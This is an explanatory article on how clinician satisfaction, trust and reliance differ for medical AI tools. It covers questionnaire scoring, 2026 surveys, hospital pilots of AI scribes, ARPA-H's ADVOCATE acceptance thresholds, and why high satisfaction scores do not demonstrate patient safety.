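# Clinician satisfaction, trust and the safe use of medical AI

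## What do satisfaction, trust and safe use mean for a clinical AI tool?

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that use machine learning to help doctors, nurses and other clinicians diagnose illness, choose treatments or keep records. Many of them are a form of clinical decision support, an older category of software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice but leaves the decision to them. A tool's effect on patients therefore depends on both its accuracy and how clinicians use its output. For this reason, hospitals and funders want to know how clinicians respond to a tool before they pay for it, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask whether they like it. Some also set a satisfaction threshold, which is a score on a satisfaction or acceptance measure that a tool must reach to pass a stage of development or be adopted.

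A high satisfaction score shows only that clinicians like the tool. Whether they believe its output, whether they act on it and whether patients are harmed have to be measured separately, because a tool can do well on any of these four and badly on another.

### The tools and what a clinician must check

A risk alert uses the vital signs and blood results in a patient's electronic record to calculate how likely the patient is to deteriorate or develop a particular condition, and it displays a warning when that likelihood passes a cutoff. The clinician must check whether the patient really has the condition, and must keep watching patients without a warning. An image reader marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, scan or tissue slide. The clinician must judge each mark and also search the rest of the image.

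Language-model assistants are chatbots that generate text in reply to typed questions about drugs, diagnoses or research. The clinician must check that the answer is true, that any cited sources support it, and that it fits the patient. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician checks the draft against what the patient said and what the examination found, then signs it.

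Some of these checks are harder than others. A clinician can check a wrong mark on a scan against the image itself, but will notice a symptom missing from a drafted note only by remembering the conversation.

### One sepsis alert, four different answers

Satisfaction is how favourably users rate their experience of a tool, usually on a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will help in an uncertain situation where the user depends on it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Use is safe when the clinician and the tool together keep patient harm acceptably low, including when the tool errs.

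Satisfaction, trust and safe use can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Dr Rao works nights on a medical ward that has an alert for sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can kill. When the alert fires, hospital policy gives her an hour to start a standard package of blood tests, antibiotics and fluid through a drip, or to write down why she did not.

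At two in the morning, a sepsis alert fires for a man with heart failure. Dr Rao doubts it because most of the alerts she has followed up were false alarms, and she suspects that his heart is causing his fast pulse and breathlessness. But overriding the alert requires a written justification that takes several minutes, while ordering the treatment package takes one click, and a dozen other patients are waiting. She orders the package, the extra fluid collects in his lungs, and he gets worse. Another patient is in the early stages of sepsis, but no alert has fired for her. Dr Rao sees her last, at six, because she has been seeing patients in the order the alerts suggested.

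A week later the hospital sends out a questionnaire, and Dr Rao gives the tool nine out of ten because the display is clear and one click orders everything. She is highly satisfied with the tool and relies on it almost completely, but she has little trust in it and her use of it is unsafe.

Her colleague Dr Weiss finds the same banner ugly and intrusive and rates it three. When he gets an alert, he goes to see the patient. He treats those who seem septic, writes justifications for the others, and does his usual round whether or not there are alerts. A manager who saw only the questionnaires would conclude that the tool works well for Dr Rao and badly for Dr Weiss.

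### Why trust does not settle reliance

The definition of trust above follows one that engineers wrote for autopilots and factory controllers, well before hospitals had machine-learning tools. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people, within organisations and towards machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. The question of trust hardly arises unless the situation is both uncertain and consequential. Dr Rao's is both, because she does not know whether the man has sepsis, and he will suffer if she gets it wrong.

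Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, one link in a chain they took from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine (how often it errs, how it works, what its makers built it for) shape the operator's attitude towards it. That attitude shapes an intention to use the machine or leave it alone, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and the operator's confidence in his or her own skill also affect use. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In Lee and See's words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The chain allows for a case like Dr Rao's, in which time pressure and hospital policy push her to act against her attitude.

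Some definitions treat trust as an intention, which is closer to behaviour than an attitude is. In an influential 1995 definition, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) build on this in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, describing a trusting clinician as willing to adopt and rely on a system's recommendations. The conference paper *Trust Us* proposes a way to connect attitude and intention, in which people form an intention by weighing their attitude towards a system against the risk they perceive. A doctor whose opinion of a chatbot stays the same could therefore consult it on the spelling of a drug name but not on the dose, where the risk seems greater.

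Defining trust as an attitude has a practical advantage for clinical tools. A researcher who defines it as willingness to rely will be tempted to infer trust from reliance, and will then wrongly record that Dr Rao trusts the tool. Separating trust from reliance also lets researchers ask whether the trust is deserved. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is, overall and from case to case, and researchers have formal ways of measuring the match. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. More trust therefore helps when the tool is better than its users think, and does harm when it is worse.

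### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, distinguish use from two errors of reliance, misuse and disuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse, which doesn't imply bad intent, is over-reliance that leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or biases their decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped.

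Lee and See give examples from outside medicine of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Wong and colleagues find both failures in health care. Clinicians override many medication warnings because the warnings are so frequent and mean so little, while radiologists who rely too heavily on computer-aided detection can read images less well.

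Clinical researchers more often use the terms over-reliance, which means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting its advice when it is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Dr Rao did not have that bias when she followed wrong advice. She hardly believed the alert, so a training course on scepticism would not help her.

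Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers setting the alarm's cutoff without considering how rare the condition is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis, and that an alert fires for 80% of them and for 10% of the other patients. It will fire for 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without, so only about 14% of the 114 alerts are true. A doctor who sees about six false alarms for each real one will soon start to dismiss the alerts, including the true ones.

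Yet a patient with an alert is still about seven times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient on that ward (14% against 2%). This is a good reason to examine the patient, as Dr Weiss usually does, but not to start treatment before doing so. Changing the cutoff would not remove the difficulty, because a stricter alert gives fewer false alarms but misses more sepsis.

Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, a category that writers on medical AI mention less often. Designers and managers commit it when they automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Parasuraman and Riley warned that it can promote both misuse and disuse. A policy that lets clinicians agree with an alert in one click but requires several minutes of typing to disagree is a fair example. The hospital is at least as much at fault as Dr Rao for what happened that night.

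### Use and trust in the 2026 surveys

Clinicians also use AI tools that they do not fully trust. The clearest evidence comes from *Clinician of the Future 2026*, a worldwide survey of doctors and nurses by Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical AI products and so has an interest in the subject. It found that 49% used AI for work. *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (Rai, 2026) reports that the survey covered 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and that only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. At least 12% of the sample therefore used AI for work without calling it trustworthy, even if everyone in the 37% was a user.

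In the nurses' edition of *Clinician of the Future*, 41% of nurses used AI for work, compared with 57% of doctors, but 42% of nurses called the tools trustworthy, a larger share than among clinicians as a whole. Trust also varied widely by country. Rai reports that 54% of clinicians in Japan called AI tools trustworthy, compared with 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States.

These trust figures all concern AI tools in general, but a doctor may have good reason to trust the AI scribe she uses daily while doubting other tools.

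American surveys found far higher use, partly because their respondents and questions were different. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew on responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. The association listed 17 uses of AI and asked physicians which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. The association's headline claim that over 80% of respondents use AI professionally also counts a further 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. Its own chart labels the combined 81% "any awareness or use".

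The claim that use has doubled since 2023 has a related weakness, because the 2023 figure of 38% came from a questionnaire with no option for respondents who were unsure. On the stricter count, use rose from 38% to 72%, which is still a steep increase. Press accounts add to the confusion. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives the 72% figure but reports a sample of 2,051.

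Those physicians most often used AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis. The American Medical Association also found that 76% saw an advantage for patient care in AI tools, while 40% were as concerned as they were excited about AI's growing use. A physician could see an advantage in these tools without considering them trustworthy.

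The highest figure comes from a survey by the polling firm Gallup and the non-profit group West Health, which defined use most broadly. Axios' *1 big number* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents had used an AI tool or chatbot for a work task at some point in the past year, so a single query would count. Axios calls the respondents primary care physicians, while Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) uses the broader term "clinicians" and gives a sample of 1,007 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Just over half (53%) had used AI to review test results or images, which goes well beyond looking things up.

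*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a survey by Doximity, an online physician network that offers its members its own AI tools. More than half of physicians said they used AI daily, but physicians also remained worried about its accuracy.

Safe use requires clinicians to catch a tool's errors. The surveys offer only indirect evidence on this, mostly about preparation. Only 20% of the West Health-Gallup respondents had received any formal training in AI. The American Medical Association found that 73% of its physicians had some training, but it counted training from any source, including AI companies, and only 11% of those with training had received "a lot". In a 2026 survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, another vendor, even clinicians who knew their organisation had AI policies were often unsure what the policies required of them.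 *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, Wolters Kluwer's report, says that 35% of these clinicians knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy and reliability of a tool's output, and 22% said their organisation had set out which responsibilities fall to the clinician and which to the tool.

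## How is clinician satisfaction measured, and where do the thresholds come from?

The surveys in the previous section covered AI tools in general, but a hospital deciding on one tool has to ask the clinicians who used it, usually with a ready-made questionnaire. Few of these questionnaires began in medicine. The most common came from office computing, another from market research and another from aviation. Each produces a score, and a manager can set a pass mark for it even if the score has little to do with patients.

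### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, asks respondents to rate ten statements about a product from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so a careless respondent who gives all ten the same rating produces a score of 50.

Scoring takes three steps. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the answer. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the answer from 5. Every statement now contributes between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 stretches it to a scale from 0 to 100:

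SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) over odd items + sum of (5 − answer) over even items]

Suppose a doctor answers 4 to every odd-numbered statement and 2 to every even-numbered one. Each odd-numbered statement contributes 4 − 1 = 3 points and each even-numbered one contributes 5 − 2 = 3, for a total of 30 points, which scales to a score of 75. This score is not a percentage, so it does not mean that 75% of users are satisfied or that the tool is right 75% of the time.

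Readers usually compare SUS scores with 68, which UXPA Magazine's *SUStisfied?* gives as the average across almost 500 studies with more than 5,000 users. The products studied included business and consumer software, websites and mobile phones. MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Comparing SUS to a Benchmark* also treats 68 as about average and scores above 80 as very good, and it gives Microsoft Word a score of 74.7 in 2020. The doctor in the example therefore finds her tool about as usable as people find Word.

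A hospital that adopts 68 as its threshold is checking whether a tool is at least as pleasant to use as a typical product in that collection. This is reasonable, but an average can only be used to compare a tool with other products. Nobody derived the figure by working out how usable a sepsis alert has to be before it does more good than harm.

The ten statements cover whether respondents would like to use the system often, whether it is needlessly complex, whether it is easy to use and whether they would need technical help. They also cover how well its functions fit together, whether it is inconsistent, how quickly most people would learn it and how cumbersome it is. The last two concern how confident respondents felt using it and how much they had to learn before they could start. None of the ten covers whether the output is correct or causes harm.

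Two of these statements are close to being about safety. A doctor who had noticed contradictory advice might agree that the system was inconsistent, but another would take that statement to be about menus and buttons. The statement about confidence is a bigger problem, because a confident user raises the score whether or not her confidence is justified. It also has little effect on the score, since a doctor who gave the most favourable answer to the other nine statements but strongly disagreed that she felt confident using the system would still give the tool 90.

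A hospital can look at the answers to each statement separately. *Item Benchmarks for the System Usability Scale* (Lewis and Sauro, 2018) provides equations that convert a target for the whole scale into a target for each statement. A low score for confidence could then prompt questions even if the total met its target, though the score would still measure only how confident clinicians feel.

Usability can affect safety, since a cluttered screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug. Gomes and Ratwani (2019), in *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability*, explain that US certification rules on "safety-enhanced design" require vendors of electronic health records to run formal usability tests and report the results, including users' satisfaction. A poor satisfaction score is therefore worth investigating. Users who give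 a good score did not find the screen confusing, but they may also have found the advice clear when it was wrong.

### Recommendation, workload and burnout

The net promoter score is based on one question: "How likely are you, from 0 to 10, to recommend this product to a colleague?" People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to +100. Answers of 7 or 8 count only toward the total number of respondents. Whether a score is good again depends on what it is compared with. MeasuringU found an average of −14 in its database of websites.

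The subtraction also discards information that matters for a clinical tool. A score of +30 can mean 30% promoters and no detractors, or 65% promoters and 35% detractors. In the second case, more than a third of the clinicians have a serious complaint, and someone should find out whether it is about the tool's appearance or about missed diagnoses.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency developed in the 1980s, measures how demanding a task felt. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. In the original method, they also compare the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose which factor in each pair contributed more to their workload. These choices determine how much weight each factor gets in the overall average. Many researchers skip this step and take an unweighted average.

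Only the performance rating concerns the quality of the work, and the clinician gives that rating herself. If an AI scribe left a drug allergy out of a note and she did not notice, she will think she did well. A fall in workload is also ambiguous, because the tool may have taken over some of her work or she may have stopped checking its output.

Burnout scales measure the effect of an AI tool even less directly. On the Maslach Burnout Inventory, staff report how often they feel emotionally drained, detached from the people they care for, or effective in their work. The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index has questions about exhaustion and detachment and others about whether work feels worthwhile, and researchers average the answers to each set of questions. These scores reflect a person's whole job, so they also vary with staffing, pay and the time of year. To attribute a change to an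 AI tool, a hospital needs scores from before and after it introduced the tool, and preferably also from a similar group of clinicians who did not get it.

Researchers treat usability, workload and burnout as separate quantities that may influence one another. In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020) measured all three among US physicians. They used a statistical method called mediation analysis to test whether workload accounts for the link between a hard-to-use record system and burnout.

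Many hospitals just ask clinicians how satisfied they are overall. *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* suggests what their answers may reflect. Doctors who found it easy to locate relevant information in their record system were 14 percentage points more likely to be very satisfied with it. The difference was 11 points each for a good fit with their workflow and useful alerts, and 9 for easy data entry. Readability and the amount of information on each screen made no detectable difference. The study covered record systems, not AI tools, but the results suggest that doctors are satisfied with software that helps them do their daily work.

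### Acceptability, trust and the thumbs-up button

Acceptability scales measure whether people welcome a new way of working. In the Acceptability of Intervention Measure, which researchers use across health care, respondents rate four statements from 1 to 5, saying that they approve of the intervention, find it appealing, like it and welcome it. The score is the average of the four ratings. Questionnaires based on the technology acceptance model, a 1980s theory of why people take up new software, cover how useful and how easy to use a product seems. Both kinds of scale can help buyers predict whether clinicians will adopt a tool.

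Trust questionnaires are more relevant to safety. The best-known one for automation, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has twelve statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some express trust, such as that the system is dependable, and others express suspicion, such as that the respondent is wary of it. Researchers reverse the ratings of the suspicious statements before averaging. Unlike the SUS, this questionnaire mentions harm, in a statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. But the ratings record what respondents expect, and they may have no way of knowing whether they are right. An average of 6 out of 7 is therefore reassuring only if the tool's error rate is low enough to justify that trust.

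Some evaluators use satisfaction as a stand-in for trust. Digital Health Canada's *CHIEF Executive Forum Clinical AI Toolkit*, a guide for hospital executives, includes a library of measures and describes one of them, user satisfaction, as representing "user trust and acceptance". Such an evaluation would classify Dr Rao as a trusting user because she gave her sepsis alert nine out of ten, even though she doubted most of its warnings.

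In-app ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside an answer or a draft note. The toolkit recommends them as a simple signal of perceived usefulness and early trust, but warns of self-report bias. One advantage over questionnaires is that each click belongs to a particular output that someone can check later. But clinicians usually click before a blood test or a readmission has shown whether the answer was right. For most of them, clicking is also optional. If a chatbot gives 5,000 answers and receives 90 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, its approval rate is 90%, but only 2% of its answers were rated.

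### Who answers, and who does not

A similar problem affects every questionnaire. Suppose 40 clinicians answer a survey about a new tool and 32 of them (80%) are satisfied. If the 40 are a random sample of a large staff, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such surveys. A hospital with a 75% threshold would pass the tool, although the result is compatible with a true share well below 75%.

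Suppose the hospital had sent the survey to 133 clinicians, and 93 never replied. The true share of satisfied clinicians could then be anywhere from 24% (32 of 133), if all 93 were dissatisfied, to 94% (125 of 133), if all 93 were satisfied. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers alone aren't enough to work out the true share, because it depends on why people didn't reply. Some were busy, and others may have given up on the tool in the first week and seen no reason to fill in a form.

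A larger survey reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. With ten times as many people at every stage (1,330 asked, 400 replies, 320 satisfied), the confidence interval shrinks to between 76% and 84%, but the range that allows for clinicians who did not reply stays at 24% to 94%. To narrow that range, the hospital has to follow up with some of the non-responders, ideally a random sample, and check the usage records for people who stopped using the tool.

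Average scores need the same caution. If 20 clinicians give a tool a mean SUS score of 82, with a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the tool's true score could plausibly be 78. With the same mean and standard deviation, the hospital would need more than 200 respondents to show that the true score exceeds a threshold of 80, and few pilots have that many users.

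### Two health systems that scaled up after a pilot

*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes how McLeod Health, a non-profit group of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, chose an AI scribe. It also explains why the group offered the scribe throughout its system after a pilot with 49 clinicians.

The selection began with three McLeod physicians acting out 15 consultations, with staff playing the patients, while the vendors' products recorded them. The scenes included interruptions and contradictory relatives. A panel of 25 evaluators then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points and vendor 2 second with 44, and the physicians on the panel put them in the same order.

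The two leading vendors then demonstrated how their products worked inside the hospital's record system. Nearly 20 physicians saw both demonstrations and voted, and 90% preferred vendor 2. Technical reviewers agreed, mainly because vendor 2's product could summarise charts and take spoken commands as well as write notes. McLeod's leaders cancelled a planned side-by-side trial of the two products in real clinics and took vendor 2 into the pilot.

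There is a case for their decision, because a slightly better note is of little use if clinicians find the product too awkward to use, and the panel had ranked vendor 2's notes second but had not rejected them. But the cancelled trial was the only step that would have compared the two products' notes in routine care.

McLeod set no numerical thresholds for the pilot. Frost and colleagues write that they would count it a success if clinical value and clinicians' acceptance justified the cost. One month after the pilot ended, 18 of the 49 clinicians answered a questionnaire. Their median rating was 8 out of 10 for satisfaction and 7.5 for accuracy, yet all 18 gave the highest possible answer when asked whether they would recommend the product, producing a net promoter score of +100.

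Because 31 clinicians did not respond, the share of the whole group who would have given a 10 could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. McLeod had also limited the pilot to clinicians in the top 30% for efficiency at documentation, who may not find the same faults as slower colleagues. Besides the survey, the evidence included time spent on notes, billing and patients' opinions. Leaders judged the pilot a success and extended the product to the rest of the system, where 250 clinicians had started using it by the time of the report. Frost has disclosed that the vendor invited him to join its advisory board after he submitted the paper.

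Positive feedback from clinicians was also a primary consideration in Presbyterian Healthcare Services' decision to expand its use of RhythmX beyond a pilot, according to *How Presbyterian Built a Governance-First Strategy for AI* (Cheney, 2026). RhythmX is an AI platform that summarises patients' records and offers decision support in primary care. Lori Walker, Presbyterian's chief medical information officer, told Cheney that the feedback was one element of a stepwise approach, and that Presbyterian ran the pilot because it wanted to do its own clinical validation. Cheney gives no scores for the feedback or the validation, so an outsider cannot tell how much each counted.

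### The ADVOCATE thresholds

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, has gone further and set numerical thresholds for user acceptance. Its ADVOCATE programme is funding the development of two kinds of AI agent, software that can carry out a series of tasks with some independence. A patient-facing agent will advise people with heart disease between appointments and change some of their prescriptions by itself. A supervisory agent will monitor it and decide which of its actions can go ahead and which a clinician should review.

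ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals that the agency issued in January, sets targets for two development phases of 12 months each. These are the ones most relevant to acceptance and safety:

| Agent | Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory | User Acceptance Test score for the clinician app (0–100) | above 80 | above 90 |
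| Supervisory | Ability to ascertain the patient-facing agent's accuracy | above 85% | above 95% |
| Patient-facing | User Acceptance Test score | above 85 | above 95 |
| Patient-facing | Appropriateness of triage | above 85% | above 95% |
| Patient-facing | Serious error rate | below 5% | below 3% |

The clinicians' score and the serious error rate apply to different software. Clinicians rate the app they use to interact with the supervisory agent, while the error rate applies to the patient-facing agent. ARPA-H lists the patient-facing agent's own acceptance score under patient experience. The supervisory agent has several accuracy targets, but none expressly limits how many serious errors it may let through.

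ARPA-H does not define the User Acceptance Test score in its metrics. In software development, a user acceptance test is normally a trial before release, in which the intended users work through a set of tasks to confirm that the product meets the agreed requirements. There is no standard way to turn the resulting list of passes and failures into a score out of 100. If the score means the percentage of tasks that users completed, a result just above 80 would leave almost one task in five unfinished. If it means a SUS score, 90 is very hard to reach. Clinicians would have to give the product an average of at least 36 of the 40 available points, whereas Microsoft Word gets about 30. The metrics also include no reason for choosing 80 and 90, and no minimum number of users.

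The serious error rate has a larger gap in its definition, because ARPA-H specifies neither what makes an error serious nor whether the percentage is of exchanges, patients or something else. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 patients each have 100 exchanges with the agent in a year. A 3% rate would mean 3,000 exchanges with a serious error if it is measured per exchange, but 30 affected patients if it is measured per patient. A developer could therefore meet the target on the first measure and miss it by a wide margin on the second.

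The number of cases tested also matters. Even if evaluators find no serious errors, they need about 100 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 3%. If they find one, they need nearly 160.

Later amendments do not answer these questions. The contract notice, ARPA-H's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), lists the sections that the agency revised on 5 and 23 February, and the section on metrics is not among them. The February changes narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure, as Apadula explains in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*. ARPA-H's list of documents still showed the 23 February amendment as the latest after the 1 April deadline for proposals. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* defines neither measure.

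Definitions may well follow. Under the call for proposals, an independent evaluator and the participating health systems will develop and refine the metrics, and ARPA-H has since hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as its evaluator. Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, reported the awards on 11 September, so the work has only just begun. The evaluator's first study should start nine months in, and the percentages will be meaningful only if the definitions exist by then.

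It is also unclear how strictly ARPA-H will enforce the thresholds. Apadula, whose consultancy helps companies win federal contracts, tells applicants that they must meet the defined metrics to advance. But under the call for proposals, continuation is at the government's sole discretion and may depend on several factors, including progress against the metrics and available funding. Individual contracts could be stricter, since ARPA-H makes some payments conditional on milestones. However, the agency chose only one team, at Stanford University, to build the supervisory agent. If that team's app scored 78 with clinicians, strict enforcement would leave the programme with no agent to supervise the patient-facing ones, and it is hard to imagine ARPA-H accepting that.

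### When satisfaction can offset a weak safety result

Once a hospital has several results for a tool, it needs a rule for combining them. Under an all-must-pass rule, the tool has to reach a minimum on every measure. Under an offsetting scorecard, each result carries a weight, and only the weighted total has to reach a minimum. The choice can reverse a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a hospital scores two tools out of 100 on three measures, with weights of 40% for satisfaction, 30% for time saved and 30% for safety:

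| | Satisfaction | Time saved | Safety | Weighted total | Scorecard (total of at least 75) | All-must-pass (at least 70 on each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 95 | 90 | 50 | 80 | passes | fails |
| Tool B | 70 | 75 | 95 | 79 | passes | passes |

Tool A ranks first on the scorecard because its popularity and speed make up for its poor safety result. With satisfaction weighted at 40% and safety at 30%, every 3 extra points of satisfaction cancel a loss of 4 points on safety. Few hospital boards would agree to that trade-off if someone stated it explicitly, but they accept it when they approve the weights.

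A hospital can make the same trade-off without writing down any weights. At McLeod, vendor 2's workflow and extra functions outweighed vendor 1's lead in the blinded ranking of notes, but McLeod had not written down beforehand how large a lead they could outweigh.

Published frameworks tend to list measures separately and leave users to set the weights and pass marks. Jacob, Brasier and colleagues (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, reviewed 44 studies and sorted their criteria into seven groups, with acceptability and trust in one group, performance in another and technological safety in a third. Digital Health Canada's library also has separate entries for satisfaction, error rate and observed harm, but sets no pass marks or weights. Because executives select the measures they want, a hospital could evaluate a tool only on satisfaction,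 ease of use and hours saved, which would give error rate and observed harm zero weight.

When an agent must pass every measure, each added measure makes it more likely that a good agent will fail. ARPA-H lists 16 measures for the patient-facing agent. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing all 16 is 0.95^16, or about 44%. A funder that applied the rule strictly would reject more than half of such agents, some for a slow response time or one unlucky sample. This is a fair reason for ARPA-H to keep some discretion, though the same discretion would allow it to overlook a high error rate in an agent that users love.

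A hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by setting minimums only for the measures on which it would never compromise, such as serious errors, and letting strong results on some of the other measures make up for weak results on others. Low satisfaction would then count against a tool without ruling it out, which seems right when the dissatisfied clinician is someone like Dr Weiss, who uses his alert well but finds it ugly. But a minimum for safety works only if someone has counted the errors. For McLeod's pilot, the only figure Frost and colleagues report on the accuracy of the notes is the clinicians' own rating of 7.5 out of 10.

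## Why does meeting a satisfaction target not show that a tool is safe?

A hospital that treats a high satisfaction score as a sign of safety is relying on an argument that people rarely write down. The argument is that clinicians would notice if the tool made dangerous mistakes, because they are trained to recognise danger to patients, are accountable for what happens to those patients, and use the tool many times a day. They would not then say that they liked it, so a tool that most of them like is probably safe.

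Satisfaction scores can reveal some faults. If a scribe crashed twice a day, its score would fall within a week. But concluding that a tool is safe because it met a satisfaction target requires three assumptions, each partly true at best: that people like the tools they perform well with, that clinicians notice a tool's serious errors, and that clinicians who are happy with a tool still check its output.

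### How closely liking follows performance

Researchers on human-computer interaction have long asked whether people like the software they perform best with. Bailey (1993) argued that designers should keep preference and performance apart, because only a performance test can ensure that people will perform acceptably. Nielsen and Levy (1994) drew the same distinction in *Measuring usability*, with more encouraging results. Hornbæk and Law (2007) report in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* that Nielsen and Levy examined 57 studies and found that users preferred the system they performed best with in about three-quarters of cases. Sauro, in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, gives their correlation between performance and preference as 0.44.

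A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 81% of the variation in preference unrelated to performance.

Nielsen and Levy had to work from published summaries, which often lacked statistical detail. Hornbæk and Law asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data and obtained usable data from 73. They found weaker links. The correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness (mostly error rates and task completion) was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.06, across the 39 studies that measured both. The correlation between satisfaction and efficiency, mostly speed, was 0.20. Preference was still somewhat informative, since error rates were about 13% with the interfaces users preferred and 18% with the others.

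In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) analysed data from 90 usability tests with more than 2,000 users. Users' ratings followed their performance fairly well when they rated each task straight after doing it. The link was much weaker when they rated the whole product at the end, as people do with the System Usability Scale (SUS).

| Source | Quantities compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
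|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Levy | Preference and performance | 0.44 | 19% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Satisfaction and effectiveness | 0.16 | 3% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Satisfaction and efficiency | 0.20 | 4% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating after each task and errors | −0.44 | 19% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Rating at the end of the test and errors | −0.16 | 3% |

However, Kortum and Peres found "reasonably strong positive correlations" between SUS scores and task success in both a field study and a laboratory study, for individual users and for whole systems. Someone choosing between two booking systems could reasonably expect more people to manage to use the one with the higher SUS score.

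But in most of this research, users could see how well they had done. Typical tasks in Sauro and Lewis's data were filing an expense report and putting paper in a printer. Hornbæk and Law left out driving and aviation, where mistakes can kill people. A doctor, by contrast, may sign an incorrect note or follow bad advice and see nothing to suggest a mistake.

Even in office software, users sometimes give top ratings to tasks they have failed. Sauro examined 5,594 failed tasks and found that users had given 14% of them the highest possible rating. He thinks a major reason is that users don't always know they have failed. Top-rated tasks failed less often than tasks overall, but the failure rate was still about 17%, compared with 29% overall.

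People are also unreliable judges of their own accuracy. Six of Hornbæk and Law's studies measured both how well participants did and how well they thought they had done. The average correlation between the two was 0.22, but it varied so much between studies (from −0.23 to 0.80) that it was not distinguishable from zero. Six studies is a small sample, but the finding is relevant to pilots like McLeod's, in which clinicians rated the accuracy of their own notes.

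### Two hundred notes without a noticed error

Suppose that 500 clinicians use an AI scribe and each signs 200 notes before the hospital sends out its questionnaire. The scribe saves two minutes a note but makes a serious error, such as leaving out a drug allergy, in one of every 1,000 notes. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Every clinician feels the benefit 200 times and saves almost seven hours. The chance that a clinician meets no serious error at all is the chance of a sound note, multiplied by itself 200 times:

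0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

About 82% of the clinicians will therefore have had no serious error in any of their notes. The others will not necessarily see theirs, because an omission is easy to miss in a fluent draft. If clinicians notice 30% of the serious errors they meet, the chance of noticing one in any given note is 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003, and the chance of noticing none in 200 notes is:

0.9997^200 ≈ 0.94

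So 94% of clinicians will have noticed no serious error and can truthfully say they have had no trouble with the scribe. But the 500 clinicians have produced 100,000 notes containing about 100 serious errors. They will have caught about 30 of these and signed notes containing the other 70.

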